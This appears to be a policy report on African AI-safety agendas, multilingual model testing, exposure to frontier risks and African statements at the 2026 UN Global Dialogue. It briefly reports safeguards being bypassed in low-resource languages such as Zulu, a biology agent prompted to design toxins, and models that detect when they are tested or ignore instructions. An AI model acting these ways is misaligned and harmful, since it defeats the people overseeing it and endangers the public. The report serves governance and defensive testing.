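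### The African safety agenda

The most detailed plan comes from a group led by the Global Center on AI Governance, the organisation that runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, made five proposals:

- Base AI policy on human rights, with particular attention to the people most likely to suffer economic harm.
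- Set up an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Teach people about AI and its risks, from schoolchildren to ministers.
- Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with benchmarks (standard tests) in more than 25 African languages.
- Hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

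The forum would publish an annual report on incidents and gaps in the rules, write model regulations, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 AU members. The Continental AI Strategy already calls for a yearly conference on the subject, so the AU Commission could start one without asking ministers for a new mandate.

Only part of this agenda concerns frontier AI. Segun and colleagues define safety broadly enough to include lost call-centre jobs, electronic waste and the water that data centres use. Their early-warning system would look for fake videos and incitement, not for signs that a new model could help someone make a pathogen. A government could adopt four of the five proposals and be hardly better prepared for an extreme event. The institute is the main exception, because its staff would study large-scale risks and help test the most capable models.

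The ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, concentrates on larger harms. Its researchers worked with the University of Cape Town and others on *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the way testers work, which is to imagine how a model could cause harm and then check whether it does. If they imagine a hospital with steady power, specialists and good records, a model may pass the test and still be dangerous in a clinic that has none of these.

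Many African clinics fit that description. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, according to Ireri and colleagues, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal care. Frontier models are reaching these clinics anyway. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

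Ireri and colleagues also want to change what counts as a severe risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's GDP and more than 150% of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya long before it reached the companies' threshold. The researchers propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, which would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

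A relative threshold makes sense for a government deciding what to prepare for, but it is harder for a company to use, since an ordinary software failure can easily cost $41 million. Ireri and colleagues therefore also require that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. They acknowledge that their method, which looks for existing dangers that AI makes worse, could miss entirely new ones. Their work is a guide to designing tests and does not report any test results.

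Researchers connected with both groups have proposed a quicker alternative to a new institute. In its 2025 paper on regional capacity, Brookings suggested that the Africa AI Council, the advisory body set up by Smart Africa, immediately convene a small group of safety experts and then create a permanent regional task force. The task force would check whether models used in Africa meet its safety standards, and would help countries that later set up their own teams. Pooling experts makes sense when they are scarce, though the Council was designed mainly to promote AI.

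All these proposals assume that African governments neglect safety. The best-known figure, from Segun and colleagues, is that only 11 of the 41 African countries in a global index had any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The index uses data collected between November 2021 and November 2023, before the AU and many governments had published their AI strategies, so the number is probably higher now.

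*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined newer material, including 35 speeches and official statements from ten African states and the AU, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. It rated how much attention each gave to development and safety. All 13 national texts scored high on development. On safety, Morocco and Nigeria scored high and six countries scored low. Where governments did discuss risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The ratings are judgements about a small sample, which leaves out some texts because they lacked translations. Speeches and strategies are also only part of the record, since Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had endorsed much stronger language at the Seoul summit. But the pattern matches the AU's documents, which contain little about extreme risk.

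### How exposed Africa is

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supports part of the researchers' case. In its first report, the Panel found that countries and populations bear AI's risks unevenly, and that many of the harms already happening fall hardest on disadvantaged people. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

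Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* reports that the Panel also counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no active part in the main discussions on governing AI. The figure supports the complaint about exclusion, but it is not evidence that an extreme event is more likely in Africa or would kill more people there, and the Panel's summary estimates neither.

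The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's strongest argument for acting early applies to every government. Officials need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait for proof they may miss the chance to prevent harm. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* calls this a crucial challenge and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities. A state with little money cannot prepare for everything, but it can look for measures that would be worth paying for even if the worst never happens.

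**Cyberattacks.** There is good evidence that the general threat is growing. In June 2026 a body representing the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned governments and businesses about attacks using frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave organisations a similar deadline and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of these companies sell security products and gain from alarm, but that objection applies less to the Five Eyes warning.

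Cyber defences vary widely across Africa. The International Telecommunication Union put seven African countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index. Elsewhere, police and security agencies often lack basic tools. In Interpol's 2025 assessment of cyber threats in Africa, 30% of the countries surveyed had a system for reporting incidents and 19% had a database of threats. In countries without a reporting system, a hospital may have nobody to tell when criminals lock its records, and other hospitals may get no warning.

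Figures on the attacks themselves are much weaker. Segun and colleagues cite a count of 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024. That is about nine million a day, so most must have been automated probes that did no damage, and the total does not show how many involved AI. The claim that Africa is exposed is therefore an inference from a growing global threat and uneven local defences. The inference is reasonable, but the risk depends on how much an organisation relies on digital systems. A clinic that keeps paper records has less to lose from hackers than a fully digital one, while a long outage at a mobile money company would leave people in parts of East Africa unable to buy food.

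**Biological risk.** African health services already deal with more than 160 public health emergencies a year, according to Ireri and colleagues. During the COVID-19 pandemic, African countries, which import nearly all their vaccines, waited months longer for them than rich countries did. Even if no one targeted Africa, an engineered disease released on another continent could arrive within days, and similar vaccine delays would make it deadlier.

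Some evidence suggests that misuse could begin on the continent as well. At the launch of the African safety agenda, a researcher named Akogo said he had prompted a biology AI agent that had no safeguards to design toxic substances, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). A computer design is still far from a weapon, so the demonstration mainly shows that African scientists can study these dangers themselves.

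Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, started a biosafety and biosecurity initiative in 2019, well before the current concern about AI. It has since helped governments draft laws on dangerous pathogens and train the staff who handle them. These measures would also be useful against an AI-designed pathogen, because whoever made it would probably need a laboratory or a supplier, and doctors would have to detect the illness as they would any other outbreak. Disease surveillance is therefore among the safest investments for a government worried about frontier AI, and it can be justified without a forecast about AI.

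**Loss of control.** The case for a specifically African danger is weakest here. Ireri and colleagues concluded that African conditions are more likely to reveal flaws present in models everywhere than to produce new kinds of misaligned AI. A model that behaves well in tests may go wrong when it has to handle a language, a shortage or a type of data that was rare in its training. Africa differs in its ability to respond. A ministry that uses an AI agent running on foreign servers has to rely on the supplier to notice that the agent is ignoring instructions, and to stop it.

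### Joint tests in African languages

Language is where African researchers have the clearest evidence of gaps in safety work done elsewhere. Brookings reported that models generate more false claims in African languages than in English, and that their safeguards are easier to get around in languages with little training data. GPT-4, for example, gave advice about terrorism when a user wrote in Zulu. Newer models have replaced GPT-4 several times since its release in 2023, so the example shows that the problem existed but not how serious it is in current models.

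The international network of AI safety institutes examined the problem more systematically in 2025. Singapore's institute led the exercise, and Kenya took part alongside Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, South Korea and Britain. The teams tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages including Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An AI system graded the answers and people checked them.

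The models' protections varied with the language and the type of harm, and tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Human reviewers and the AI grader sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable, and a literal translation could lose the cultural detail that made a request harmful. A company that tests its model in Kiswahili by translating English questions and using another model to grade the answers may therefore overestimate its safeguards.

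The exercise covered one of roughly 2,000 African languages and did not use the most capable models of the time. It also did not test whether a model would help with biological weapons. In a further exercise in July 2025, Kenya and its partners tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, but mainly to learn how to run such tests.

Even so, these exercises are the best evidence that African participation can improve safety for everyone. Anyone can translate a request, so a user in London could exploit a gap in a model's Kiswahili safeguards. Finding such gaps requires people who know the language well, and a frontier company in California has few of them. Segun and colleagues have good reason to ask for benchmarks in more languages, although they want them mainly for detecting disinformation. The same translators and reviewers could also check whether a model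 refuses dangerous requests.

### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a password secret on its way to the bank and lets a phone check that an update is genuine. The companies said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public.

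The weaknesses do not affect the "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Cryptographers designed these newer methods, which use different mathematics, to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Governments learned of the problem at different times:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| "In recent months", with no date given | The companies find the weaknesses and "promptly" tell the US government |
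| No date given | The United States briefs Britain's cybersecurity agency |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency urges the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to change their cryptography at once |
| 5 December | The companies tell the public |

The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports the British briefing, and Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reports the warning of 2 December. In their statement, the companies named only the United States government. African governments may have been told privately, but the statement gives none of them a right to be told, and Kenya's membership in the network of safety institutes does not appear to include a promise that it will be.

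Suppose an African government outside this circle runs a tax website, a national identity card and a payment system for banks. Its officials first need a list of every place where these systems use cryptography, including products bought from contractors who may have left the country. Many governments do not have such a list. The officials then have to decide what to change first. American officials who know which algorithms are weak can start with the systems that use them, but the African officials have to suspect every older method that the post-quantum standards replace, so they have more work to do and fewer people to do it.

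Updating software will protect part of the traffic to the tax website at little cost, because current browsers and large cloud companies already support post-quantum methods. Medical files, diplomatic messages and other data that must stay secret for years should be protected early, because a spy can record them now and read them later. The identity card is harder to update. If its chip cannot run the new methods, the government may have to reissue millions of cards, and it should at least stop ordering the old ones. Changes to the payment system must be coordinated with the banks that use it.

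Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner, after previously expecting to take several more years. Both have many more engineers than a ministry with three, which would do well to finish its list by then. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent, so there is time for an orderly change if governments start.

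This example supports early preparation more than it supports an African testing institute. The institute would not have found the weaknesses, because the companies were testing models that nobody outside them could use. The remedy is also public, since NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024 and any country can adopt them free of charge. African states lacked advance notice and enough information to set priorities.

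They will probably lack it again. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described earlier discoveries, which affected no system in use. The company shared the more sensitive findings far less widely, with good reason, since each additional government increases the chance of a leak. But a government can prepare for an attack without knowing how it works. The AU could ask the United States, Britain and the companies to give a named contact on the continent early advice on which systems to replace, without revealing the method. Asking would cost almost nothing, and if the request were refused, African states would at least know not to count on such advice.

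### The case against

The most common objection is that Africa has more urgent problems. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, said in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan quote both. Africa has so few AI specialists that any time they spend on hypothetical pandemics would leave less for work on present harms.

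Some critics also doubt that AI safety research is meant to protect Africans. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Black racism in the AI safety literature it examined, and concluded that the field does not intend to save everyone from catastrophe. On this view, an African government that adopts the field's priorities would focus on dangers that worry people elsewhere while biased systems continue to harm its own citizens.

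Iluobe and Selvan reply that safety cannot be left for later, because disinformation, the misuse of surveillance and job losses have already arrived. They are right, but this only partly answers the objection, because these are the present harms that the critics want to put first. The urgency of these harms does not show that a government should also spend money on guarding against engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape control.

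A better answer is that much of the spending overlaps. A system for reporting cyber incidents helps against both ordinary criminals and frontier models. Disease surveillance also catches cholera, and people who test a model in Hausa can look for insults as well as dangerous instructions. Africa's record of outbreaks and the joint tests support this answer, but it covers only measures that are useful now. It would not justify an African laboratory that works solely on loss of control. The complaint about racism also has merit, and African researchers could answer it best by testing for both kinds of harm, as the agenda of Segun and colleagues would allow.

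Another objection is that African governments have little influence over frontier AI developers. They can't decide when OpenAI releases a model or how Anthropic trains one. If an African institute found a serious flaw, the developer could choose not to fix it. And if American and British testers make a model safer, it becomes safer in Lagos at no cost to Nigeria. Ireri and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this objection by concluding that the causes of misalignment are largely the same everywhere. A finance minister could fairly ask why Africa should pay for research that will benefit it anyway.

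African institutions can protect themselves without influence over developers. A central bank, for example, can replace its cryptography whether or not a company listens to it. The free benefits are also incomplete, since the joint tests found differences between languages that English-speaking testers could have missed. There is evidence for both points, but much less that Africa could change the companies' behaviour. Segun and colleagues want the AU forum to bargain with technology companies on behalf of all its members, and governments could refuse to buy models for clinics until someone has tested them under local conditions. These ideas are plausible, but nobody has yet tried them on a continental scale.

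African technologists have a different worry, that safety rules written abroad will protect the leading AI companies, because a start-up in Accra could not afford the licences and audits. Limits on releasing open models would hurt most, because African developers depend on these models. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, rivals leading paid ones at a fraction of the cost. An African government that endorsed strict frontier rules might help deprive its own engineers of such models.

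An African law on frontier AI could avoid direct costs to local start-ups by copying the approach of California's 2025 law, which applies only to developers whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. That is far more than any African company has attempted. The objection about open models is harder to answer, because a rule that stops a Chinese or American company from releasing one affects African users even if no African company has to obey it. But keeping open models available would not make Africa independent either, since Brookings points out that relying on them already leaves African developers "at the will of model producers".

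Iluobe and Selvan argue that the risk of bad rules is a reason to take part. Standards, contracts and infrastructure are hard to change once they are in place, and the countries involved early will shape them. They base this on the general history of technology and do not show that an African contribution has changed a frontier safety rule. But staying away also has a downside, because if African states have no experts present when others discuss limits on open models, nobody else has much reason to raise the effect on Accra.

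The objections are therefore strong against building an African copy of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would compete for scarce skilled staff and might never get to test models before their release. They carry much less weight against cyber defence, disease surveillance and language testing, which governments can treat as priorities now without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

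### The people and institutions already at work

Kenya helped to found the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and is its only African member. It had no institute of its own by July 2025, according to the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), but it still contributed to the network's joint tests. This suggests that a country can be useful to the network without an expensive institute at home.

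Kenya's membership also means that Brookings was not entirely right to describe Africa as excluded from the network, although Kenya was the only one of the AU's 55 members in it. Kenya joined as a state and has no mandate to speak for the others, so what it learns helps Malawi or Togo only if Kenyan officials pass it on. The network has since changed its name to emphasize measurement and evaluation, which may make it easier for African universities to contribute.

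Nusu Mwamanzi of Kenya, Olubunmi Ajala of Nigeria and Crystal Rugege of Rwanda were advisers to the 2025 edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. Advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The second edition, published in February 2026, involved more than 100 experts and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026).

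The University of Cape Town runs an African hub on AI safety, peace and security with the Global Center on AI Governance. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* describes plans for an honours course in AI safety and professional training. The hub is also developing lightweight tools to detect disinformation in African languages and trying to give researchers access to more AI chips, according to the initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus*. ILINA trains recent graduates to work on AI and global catastrophic risk, and has sought money to pay its junior fellows $12,000 each, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*.

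These programmes are small and their funding is fragile. Canada's development research centre and the British foreign ministry pay for the Cape Town hub, so even the effort to give Africa its own view of AI safety depends on foreign governments. A post on a forum for effective altruists, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, claims that the people doing this work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". This informal guess is probably too low, since *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* alone has 25 authors, though many of them work mainly on other subjects and some live abroad.

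Testing AI models is expensive for a university department in Ouagadougou, but it costs little compared with the funds that African bodies have proposed for AI infrastructure. Ireri and colleagues put the price of a leading commercial model at $10 or more per million output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. At $10 per million, a project using 50 million output tokens would pay $500 for them. They put the monthly bill for a project of this kind at $6,000, which would cover about 600 million output tokens at the same price. Input, repeated runs and extra models would add to the cost. A computer able to run a mid-sized open model costs between $4,500 and $9,000, and one for the largest open models costs $40,000 or more.

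The people needed to test AI models are scarcer than the computers. A good test in Amharic needs someone who knows the language, understands how models fail and will still be in the job next year. A new AU institute would have to recruit from the few places that have such people, including Cape Town and Nairobi, and could easily weaken the centres already there. Brookings suggested building the regional task force on existing centres, including ILINA. If the AU Commission did the same with its planned centre of excellence, it could pay those centres to run tests in a few widely spoken languages before governments agreed on where to put a headquarters.

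## African states at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

African governments used the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance mainly to ask for computing power, skills and money. Twenty African speakers addressed the two government plenaries, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Only a few mentioned the dangers of the most capable AI systems, all of them briefly. Three speakers referred to a common African position, but nobody read one out in either plenary.

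### A forum for talking

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, after a process led by Costa Rica and Spain. Under its mandate, governments and other interested groups meet to discuss international cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second day's plenary. They do not negotiate a treaty, and the co-chairs write a non-binding summary afterwards. A delegation can therefore ask for cheap computing power without having to bargain for it, but rich countries don't have to act on the request.

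The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. In the United Nations transcript of the first day, Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the Dialogue concerned civilian AI, but complained that AI is not confined to civilian use, since the same models and chips have reached the battlefield. The exclusion leaves out much of what the AU's Peace and Security Council has said about AI.

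The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, and the ITU and UNESCO ran its secretariat. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 member states registered. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said there were 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first. A likely reason is that a ministry can do little about safety until it has engineers and computers, which the companies and universities that write to the UN about AI usually already have.

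Apart from the plenaries, delegates discussed four themes:

- AI's social, economic, cultural and technical effects
- The AI divide
- Safe and trustworthy AI, including how different national rules can work together
- Human rights

Each of the four themes had two co-chairs, one from a government and one from outside government, and three of the eight were African. Gabon's digital minister co-chaired the first theme and Senegal's the second. Linda Bonyo, who founded the Lawyers Hub in Kenya, co-chaired the session on human rights with a Spanish minister.

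### African members of the Scientific Panel

Resolution 79/325 also set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assembles evidence and leaves decisions to governments. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, told the first plenary that the Panel's report made no specific policy recommendations because making them was the delegates' job. The Panel's members, who did not know each other in February, wrote the report in about six weeks.

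Africans led two of the Panel's seven working groups, according to the United Nations transcript. Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian computer scientist, presented the group on the science of AI. Like Bengio, she warned that models can detect when they are being tested, and she said safety checks still rely on the goodwill of the companies that build the systems. Rita Orji of Nigeria led the group on human rights, information and democracy. She said researchers have studied AI persuasion mostly in a few countries and languages, so they know least about the people most exposed to it.

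In her presentation, El-Assady spoke more directly about frontier systems than any African government did that day. But Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so her findings do not commit Egypt or any other African government.

### Who spoke and what they wanted

Over the two days of the government plenary, 20 of the 56 speakers were African (nine of 29 on the first day and 11 of 27 on the second). That is 36%, whereas African states make up 28% of the UN's members. More might have spoken if the second session had not run out of time with names still on the list.

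Most speakers had three minutes before the microphone switched off automatically. The speakers for Kenya and Somalia were among those cut off mid-sentence. Governments could submit their full statements for publication, so a subject missing from a speech may still be in the written version.

The UN's transcripts are also machine-generated, partly from interpreters' speech, and contain obvious mistakes. In the first day's transcript, Libya's leader appears to describe Africa's 1.4 billion people as 10% of the world's population, but the correct figure is about 17%. Zambia appears to assume that AI already "is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology" just before asking for cooperation on AI safety. The transcripts are safe to rely on for a point that ten ministers made, but a striking phrase that one minister used once may be an error.

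The table lists the African speakers in the order they spoke. Zambia and Senegal represented groups that include countries outside Africa.

| Speaker | Main requests | On safety or control |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | A part in writing the rules; benefits from African data | Nothing specific |
| Eswatini | Help to build local skills, research and computing | Enforceable rules; AI to grow only under human authority |
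| Lesotho | Capacity, open technology, usable public data | Human oversight, through existing regulators |
| Zambia (Group of Friends) | Finance, technology transfer, open models | Shared tools for assessing risk; shared test data |
| Republic of Congo | A global consensus on governance | Security and disinformation named as concerns |
| Algeria | A fair global agreement, with the UN at the centre | Mechanisms and measurable progress |
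| Botswana | Infrastructure, skills, technology transfer | Safeguards and regulation |
| Kenya | Affordable computing, data, finance, a role in standards | A common baseline for safety |
| Tanzania | An equal voice; infrastructure and research partnerships | Privacy and security in cross-border systems |
| Chad | Help suited to countries with modest infrastructure | Shared cybersecurity rules in Central Africa |
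| Rwanda | Harmonised African rules, infrastructure, skills, finance | Nothing specific |
| Côte d'Ivoire | A fair share of AI's benefits | Protection from ideological influence through AI |
| Senegal (capacity network) | Money, expertise and more centres for the network | Nothing specific |
| Zimbabwe | A global fund for capacity-building | Mutual recognition of ethics standards |
| Uganda | Access to computing, training and finance | Compatible standards |
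| Mozambique | Investment in infrastructure and local talent | Accountability and cybersecurity |
| Malawi | Investment in energy, computing and skills | A warning about "unacceptable risks" |
| Mali | Control over national data; African languages in AI | Clear international rules |
| Somalia | International cooperation on governing AI | Safe AI needs institutions that poor countries lack |
| Namibia | Open data, regional hubs, perhaps a fund | Open models that do not weaken safety |

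Malawi's minister gave the clearest explanation of why ministers kept raising the subject of money. According to the United Nations transcript, he said his country lacks reliable energy, connectivity and investment, yet has to meet the same high standards as everyone else. It can, he said, "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". A health ministry that cannot test a diagnostic system, for example, must either trust the seller or do without the system.

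Several speakers also worried about language. Mali wanted AI to represent African languages and cultures, and Kenya complained that many systems do not reflect African languages, data or context. On the first morning, Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, had described a machine translation error in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A message about intravenous antibiotics had become one about intravenous insecticides.

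Lesotho's deputy prime minister made the most practical suggestion, a framework for making existing data usable. She argued that many African countries have data, but that it is scattered and badly organised. A health ministry, for example, may hold years of clinic records that no program can combine because every district used a different form. Organising these records is tedious, but it costs much less than a data centre, and a government can start without waiting for decisions in Geneva.

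### Money and training

Guterres announced at the Dialogue that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had been nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public money for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. Zimbabwe explicitly backed the fund. Senegal thanked him for his report on the fund, which also proposes a platform for coordinating donors and a way to contribute equipment or expertise instead of cash.

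No African speaker named a sum. The G77 and China, represented by Uruguay, asked for "voluntary" financing, as did the group that Zambia represented. A voluntary fund is easier to agree on because it obliges no government to pay. For the same reason, African states could persuade the General Assembly to support a fund and still receive very little.

A network of training and research centres has made more progress. Saudi Arabia and Kenya launched the idea in 2025, and more than 20 countries have nominated centres. According to the United Nations transcript, the participants include Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Rwanda, and Senegal is one of the facilitators. A researcher from Senegal's Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University told the closing session that the network would connect existing centres rather than create another institution. This suits African countries that already have a good centre,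 but those without one would need help building one before they could take part.

The UN's own help is uneven. Officials presented an online hub listing more than 1,000 AI projects run by UN bodies. They counted 623 projects in capacity-building and said that only 87 projects involved more than one body. Tools and research products are the most common, with about 500 of each, while training is far less common.

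Kate Kallot, who runs the African data company Amini, described another way to transfer skills. Amini digitised millions of government records for Barbados and stored them there. Its contracts with governments require it to train local engineers and data staff over two or three years, then hand over each part of the system once those staff can run it. African governments could ask any supplier for the same clause. A small ministry might not get it from a large company, but several ministries asking together would be more likely to.

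### Zambia and the Group of Friends

Zambia's statement differed from the others because it came from the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which Zambia leads with China. The group made the usual requests for finance and technology. More unusually, according to the UN transcript, it also urged states not to use unilateral economic measures that conflict with international law and the UN Charter, and asked for stable global supply chains and non-discriminatory access to training data.

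The passage on economic measures fits China's complaints about American limits on chip exports at least as well as it fits Zambia's needs. Zambia does have an interest, since any country that rents computing power from abroad can suffer when suppliers need a licence to sell it. But a Zambian diplomat who reads out such a text also takes a side in a dispute between the two countries that build most advanced AI systems. China's minister said the same day that his government would make full use of the group to support other countries.

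The Group of Friends was more specific about safety than most African states were when speaking for themselves. It called for an international framework for cooperation on AI safety, under which countries would share risk assessment tools and safety test data. It also wanted developers to obey the laws of the countries where people use their systems, particularly those on data and information security. Shared test data would be valuable to a country like Zambia, which cannot run such tests itself. The companies and institutes that hold the most useful results are mainly in the United States, Britain and China, and the group did not explain how it would get them to share.

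### Kenya's baseline and Eswatini's limit

None of the 20 African speakers used the word "frontier", and none mentioned biological weapons. Kenya and Eswatini came nearest to the subject.

Kenya's minister for the digital economy said that national rules need not be identical but should have a "common baseline for safety". He came to this view through Kenya's work on its own public services. The government's eCitizen platform offers 22,000 services to 13 million people, and a new framework connects public systems through secure infrastructure. A baseline based on this work might require officials to control who can see a record and to log what an AI system did with it.

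Guterres had used "baseline" in a more demanding sense earlier that morning, calling for common baselines for frontier systems, with agreed methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. Kenya did not say whether its baseline would cover this. It had already supported common thresholds for severe AI risks in the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement, so it could have asked for them in Geneva without changing its policy.

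Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, went further, saying that AI systems must not regulate themselves or "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". He called voluntary principles important but insufficient, and wanted national and international rules that people can audit and enforce.

Taken literally, his demand covers recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build more capable AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, told delegates on the second day that the top companies now openly pursue this. He argued that it gives machines increasing autonomy and so makes them harder to control. To meet Eswatini's demand, a company would have to keep people in charge of decisions about training new models, and an outsider would have to be able to verify that it did.

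Eswatini has no such company to impose that on. The American government could impose it, but its representative told the second plenary that voluntary cooperation with industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. Dlamini proposed no mechanism, and he may have been thinking of more ordinary software, such as a program that changes its own rules for granting loans. Even so, his was the clearest African statement on human control in either plenary.

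### The session on safety

The session on safe and trustworthy AI gave governments more opportunity to discuss such questions. Only two African governments spoke, according to the session's transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The chairs also called on Botswana and Togo, but neither spoke.

South Africa told the session that AI was advancing far faster than governments could make policy. It mentioned bias, misinformation and cyber threats, and noted that AI was entering defence and national security. It also warned that the pursuit of digital sovereignty, though legitimate, could leave countries with separate and uneven rules. Such rules would quickly cause problems for a start-up that wants to sell in ten African countries. The AU and its Peace and Security Council have asked for more sovereignty but have said little about this drawback.

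Ethiopia wanted national systems of AI governance to work together through shared terminology, shared scientific understanding and compatible standards. It thought this would mean little unless poorer countries could take part on fair terms. Its delegate mentioned that the AU had named Abiy Ahmed its champion for AI, but spoke on behalf of Ethiopia, not the AU.

Neither South Africa nor Ethiopia discussed biological misuse or loss of control, although the *International AI Safety Report*'s lead writer raised both in the same session. They had a few minutes each and may simply have kept to the session's official subject, how to make different rules compatible.

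Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, proposed a more concrete version of Kenya's idea. She wanted countries to agree before the next Dialogue on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reporting, and tests in many languages. Countries could phase these in as their institutions allowed. She noted that 5G networks reached 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 but only 12% in Africa, so a plan that assumed good connections everywhere would fail.

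A shared reporting format would help African regulators respond to incidents abroad. If a hospital chatbot gave dangerous advice in Brazil, a regulator in Ghana could find the report, recognise the product and check whether local hospitals used it. Today that depends on somebody happening to hear about the case. Ghana could not use the format to find out whether a new model could help design a pathogen, but officials could use it to record such a finding if an institute elsewhere made it public.

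### How other groups treated frontier AI

The G77 and China, to which African states belong, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". According to the United Nations transcript, its four priorities were permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary finance, a Dialogue that leads to practical work, and better coordination inside the UN. Uruguay, speaking for the group, ran out of time during the fourth. The group wanted AI governed "responsibly", but the part of the statement Uruguay delivered did not address frontier systems as a danger.

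The European Union raised frontier AI on the second day. Its representative said that the systems were gaining abilities unimaginable even a few weeks earlier. He welcomed their potential for developing new drugs, but warned that the technology that helps run a power grid could also help criminals damage it. The EU offered to share its experience of regulation but did not ask other countries to adopt common limits on frontier models.

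Neither the African speakers nor the EU presented a plan for joint testing of frontier models, so the gap between them is smaller than it first seems. The EU described frontier systems and some of their risks, while the African speakers mostly described what they lacked. Three African states, Algeria, Eswatini and Mali, wanted more than voluntary cooperation. Algeria asked for a global agreement and Mali for a framework with clear international rules, but the three states did not say whether these should cover the most capable models.

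Tallinn said that closing the AI divide and governing risk are "not two separate agendas". In his view, the greatest dangers come from companies racing to build more capable systems, while most of the benefits come from spreading existing capabilities. If he is right, slowing the race would do little harm to a farmer in Mozambique, because she needs today's systems to work in her language more than she needs more capable ones.

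His argument is weaker from an African point of view because cheap models usually follow expensive ones by a year or two, so slowing the leading developers could also delay what everyone else gets later. African governments would want to know how long that delay might be. But as Tallinn pointed out, countries that build no frontier AI are still exposed to its accidents and misuse. They therefore have reason to care about the race even if they only want its products.

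### The missing African statement

Lesotho said it agreed with a statement "delivered" by the African Group, and Uganda said much the same a day later. The transcripts of the two government plenaries contain no statement from the African Group or the AU Commission.

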